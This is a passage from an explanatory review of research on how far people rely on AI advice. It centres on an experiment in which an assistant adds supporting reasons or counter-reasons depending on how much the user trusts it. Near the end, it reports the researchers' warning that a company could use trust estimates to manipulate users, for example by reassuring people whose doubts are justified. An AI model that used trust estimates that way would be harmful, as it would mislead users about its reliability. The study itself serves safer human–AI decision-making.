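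### Adapting to the user's trust

The remedies so far treat every user alike, but a warning that helps someone who trusts an assistant too much can make things worse for someone who trusts it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to solve this by changing what an assistant showed based on how much the user trusted it at the time.

Each participant answered 30 questions. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and answered again. They then saw the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them. One task used two-option school science questions, which online participants got right 67% of the time on their own. In the other, doctors chose among four diagnoses and were right 74% of the time. The simulated AI was right on 71% of questions, except in one version of the science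 task, where it was right on 64% and its stated confidence was too high.

Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they accepted its next diagnosis. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Asking doctors to rate their trust didn't seem to change how much they relied on the AI, since a group that was never asked relied on it about as much.

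When a user's rating was below 5, the adaptive assistant added three or four sentences supporting its next answer, and the user had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. When the rating was above 8, the assistant gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. In one case, it suggested acute laryngitis but added that pain in the right tonsil might point to tonsillitis instead.

When users' trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, the counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Showing explanations all the time worked less well and sometimes did harm, as when supporting explanations shown with every diagnosis made doctors less accurate.

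These gains involved more than a general shift toward trust or caution. Srinivasan and Thomason also added the rates of overreliance and underreliance. This sum equals 100% minus the gap between the rates at which users accepted right and wrong answers, so it would not change if users became equally more cautious about both. Supporting explanations reduced the sum by 9% to 38% when trust was low, and counter-explanations reduced it by 19% to 36% when trust was high, which means users got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

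Making users with high trust wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced overreliance, but showing users with low trust a message that the AI was thinking for ten seconds before its answer appeared didn't help. Counter-explanations also take time to read, so some of their benefit may come from slowing people down.

The researchers then repeated the science task with a real language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group. The model answered every question ten times. Its most common answer became its recommendation, and the share of attempts that gave that answer became its confidence. The supporting explanations came from attempts that reached the recommended answer, and the counter-explanations came from attempts that reached the other one.

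| When the user and the model first disagreed | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers rejected, trust below 5 | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong answers accepted, trust above 8 | 56% | 42% |
| Gap, trust below 5 or above 8 | 17 points | 32 points |
| Correct final answers, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58% | 68% |

The gap nearly doubled, perhaps partly because the model could give a counter-explanation only if at least one of its ten attempts had reached the other answer. A counter-explanation was therefore a sign that the model's attempts had disagreed, which made it a more informative cue than one GPT-4o wrote on request.

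This evidence is promising but limited. Srinivasan and Thomason report no significance test for the comparison with Llama. In the earlier experiments, a few people with very low or very high trust made many of the relevant decisions. When the researchers averaged results by person instead, most groups had fewer than ten people with enough decisions to measure overreliance or underreliance.

An assistant in everyday use would also need an estimate of how much its user trusts it. The researchers tried to estimate trust from the record of right and wrong answers, but their best method's estimates had a correlation of only .51 with users' own ratings. No method scored above 0.5 at detecting low or high trust, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Asking users to rate their trust after every answer would solve this problem but annoy many of them. The estimates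 also depended on knowing which answers were right, and that information would often be unavailable outside the laboratory.

A user who rates their trust at 9 doesn't need reasons to doubt an assistant that is right 95% of the time. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest acting on the difference between trust and accuracy rather than on trust alone, which would require knowing how accurate the assistant is on the task. They also warn that a company could use the same information to manipulate people, for example by reassuring users whose doubts are justified.

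### Whether the effects last

Most of these experiments ended within an hour, so they only show whether a remedy helps while it is on the screen. The workshop by Clerc and colleagues still affected students' behavior two days later, but nobody tested them after that. In the third experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who had been warned copied the AI's bias less when they later worked without the AI. This suggests that a remedy's effect can outlast the assistance, but not that it improves later decisions about whether to accept an AI's advice.

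Repetition could weaken some remedies. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed reminder to work best for new or occasional users, who haven't yet learned to ignore it. Users may also turn off pauses they find annoying, if the assistant lets them.

A remedy could improve decisions without making calibration faster. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, the assistant compensated for extreme trust, but the researchers didn't test whether users' trust moved closer to the assistant's accuracy. They could test this by removing the explanations after 30 questions and comparing how well both groups predict the assistant's accuracy on the next 30.
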